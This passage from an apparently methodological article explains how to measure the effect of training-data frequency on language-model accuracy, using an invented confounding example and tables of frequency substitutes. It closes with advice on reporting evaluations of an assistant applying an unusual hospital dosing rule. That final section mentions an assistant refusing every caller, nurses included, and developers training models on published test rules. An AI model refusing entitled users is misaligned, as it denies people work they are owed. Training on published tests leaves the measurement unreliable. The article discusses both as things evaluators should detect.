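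In this invented example, a model attempts 600 different requests, each about a single concept, so PMI does not apply. Half of the concepts appear 1,000 times each in the training data, and the other half appear 10,000 times each.

| Difficulty | Frequency of 1,000 | Frequency of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 of 60 correct (67%) | 192 of 240 correct (80%) |
| Hard | 80 of 240 correct (33%) | 30 of 60 correct (50%) |
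| All requests | 120 of 300 correct (40%) | 222 of 300 correct (74%) |

Without the difficulty rating, a tenfold increase in frequency appears to multiply the odds of success by 4.3, which makes b₁ equal to 1.45. But most of the rare requests are hard and most of the common ones are easy. With difficulty scored as 0 for easy and 1 for hard, the fitted equation is

log-odds of success = −1.39 + 0.69 × log₁₀(frequency) − 1.39 × difficulty.

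After adjusting for difficulty, the same increase in frequency only doubles the odds (95% interval 1.3 to 3.0). Difficulty accounted for about half of the apparent effect, measured in log-odds. The gap in accuracy shrinks from 34 percentage points overall to 13 among easy requests and 17 among hard ones.

The difficulty rating must not come from the results of the model under test, or it will absorb whatever effect frequency has. Human ratings are better, but people may rate a request as hard because its words are unfamiliar, and controlling for their ratings would then remove part of the real effect of rarity. Explaining the unfamiliar words to raters should reduce this problem. Careless ratings cause the opposite problem, because they leave some of the effect of difficulty in b₁.

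Items with a frequency of zero need their own category because zero has no logarithm. Repeated attempts at one request are not independent evidence about other requests, so the analysis should group them by request. It should also let the effect of frequency vary with difficulty, because the effect may appear only on hard tasks, as it did with o1.

### When the training data are secret

Researchers who can't see the training data have to estimate frequency indirectly. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate it from the model itself in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. The table compares that approach with the main alternatives.

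| Substitute for training counts | Evidence on how well it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public text collections | Five collections rank factual questions similarly, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 (Kandpal and colleagues) | Omits private and synthetic data |
| Public image collections | Concept counts in pairs of collections have correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 (Udandarao and colleagues) | Agreement depends on the pair |
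| General word-frequency lists | Models assign steadily lower probability to sentences as their words get rarer (White and Arase) | Can't rank the rarest words |
| Code repositories | Two ways of counting agree on the most common and the rarest of five esoteric languages | Estimates of rarity relative to Python differ more than a hundredfold |
| The model's own probabilities | Hardly better than guessing the average count (Merullo and colleagues) | Partly circular |

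The high correlations are less reassuring for rare items, because two collections can agree that Paris appears far more often than wormsnakes and still disagree about which of two snakes is rarer. Word lists can also omit the rarest words. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) looked up 429 rare English words in a standard frequency list, which gave a frequency of zero for six of them. The list would give the same figure for an invented word, so the paper needed other evidence that the six were real.

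Counts also disagree when concepts are ambiguous. Wen and colleagues compared their simple caption counts with counts that used language models to find synonyms and interpret captions. The two agreed well for most sets of concepts but not for texture names, which are often vague.

Merullo and colleagues could check their estimates of training frequency because they used open models with public training data. A model's accuracy and the probability it gave to a correct fact were, even together, almost useless for estimating how often the names in that fact had appeared. A measure of the model's internal structure worked better. For some relations, such as which instrument a musician plays, a single linear formula can turn the model's representation of almost any musician into its representation of the right instrument. These formulas work better for relations whose names often appear together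 in training, so how well they work helps estimate frequency.

With this measure, about 70% of the estimates for single names were within a factor of ten of the true count, roughly 30 percentage points more than without it. Some estimates were far off, such as the one for the constellation Boötes, which was 346 times too high. The true count for Princess Diana was 27,094, but the estimate was 5,826 when it came from a question about Prince William's mother and 131 when it came from the same question about Prince Harry. The method barely beat guessing the average at estimating how often two names appeared together, which matters more for facts and combinations.

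Even accurate estimates from a model would need careful interpretation, because the probabilities a model assigns depend on what it has learned. Using them to predict the same model's success is therefore partly circular.

Random errors in a frequency estimate make the effect of frequency look too small. In a linear regression with one predictor,

estimated slope = true slope × V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of the true log frequencies and E is the variance of the errors. If both equal 1, a real gain of 6 percentage points per tenfold increase appears as a gain of 3. If a researcher tests only rare items, so that V falls to 0.25 while E stays the same, it appears as 1.2. Logistic regression behaves in roughly the same way. A test made up entirely of rare items therefore needs better counts than a test that also includes common ones.

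Systematic errors in frequency estimates can make the slope too small or too large. Undercounting every item by the same factor leaves the slope unchanged, but undercounting rare items more than common ones exaggerates the differences in frequency, so the gain per estimated tenfold increase comes out too small. The slope can come out too large if the estimates also reflect how easy the items are, perhaps because people write more online about easy problems than hard ones.

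Adding a difficulty rating doesn't fix a poor frequency estimate. If rare items tend to be hard, the regression may attribute part of frequency's effect to difficulty. Running the analysis with two different frequency estimates would at least show how much the conclusion depends on the choice of estimate.

### Reporting results for unusual safety rules

A report on the hospital's rule should state separately how often the assistant gives a dose to someone who should not have one and how often it refuses a nurse who should have one. A combined rate would hide the fact that an assistant refuses everyone.

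Both rates need a comparison, which could come from testing a familiar rule of the same length and structure on the same calls. For example, the rule could let the assistant disclose appointment times only to callers who give a date of birth. SafePyramid lacks this control. The report should also include how accurately people apply the same policies after reading them, so that readers can see whether the unusual rule is simply harder to apply.

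Testers should also report how they estimated exposure, separately for pretraining and post-training, and acknowledge where they could only guess. For a rule with a strong default, they also need to estimate how common the default is.

Evaluators should report results for each rule, with the number of attempts, because an average over 50 rules can hide one that the assistant always breaks. If an assistant makes no mistakes in 100 independent calls, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 calls without a mistake. Evaluators should test the assistant with the tools and reasoning settings that the hospital will use, and score what it does, not how well it describes the rule.

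It is useful to sort the errors by likely cause. If the assistant refuses a nurse in the same words it uses for everyone else, it is probably falling back on its default. If it gives a dose to a caller who merely mentions a nurse, it has probably misapplied the exception.

The report should give the date any of the rules became public, and results on unpublished rules of a different kind. Spiesberger and colleagues similarly recommend reporting a related benchmark on which the model scores well above chance. If later models improve on the published rules but not on the unpublished ones, their developers have probably trained them on the published kind, and the published test no longer measures how they handle unfamiliar rules.
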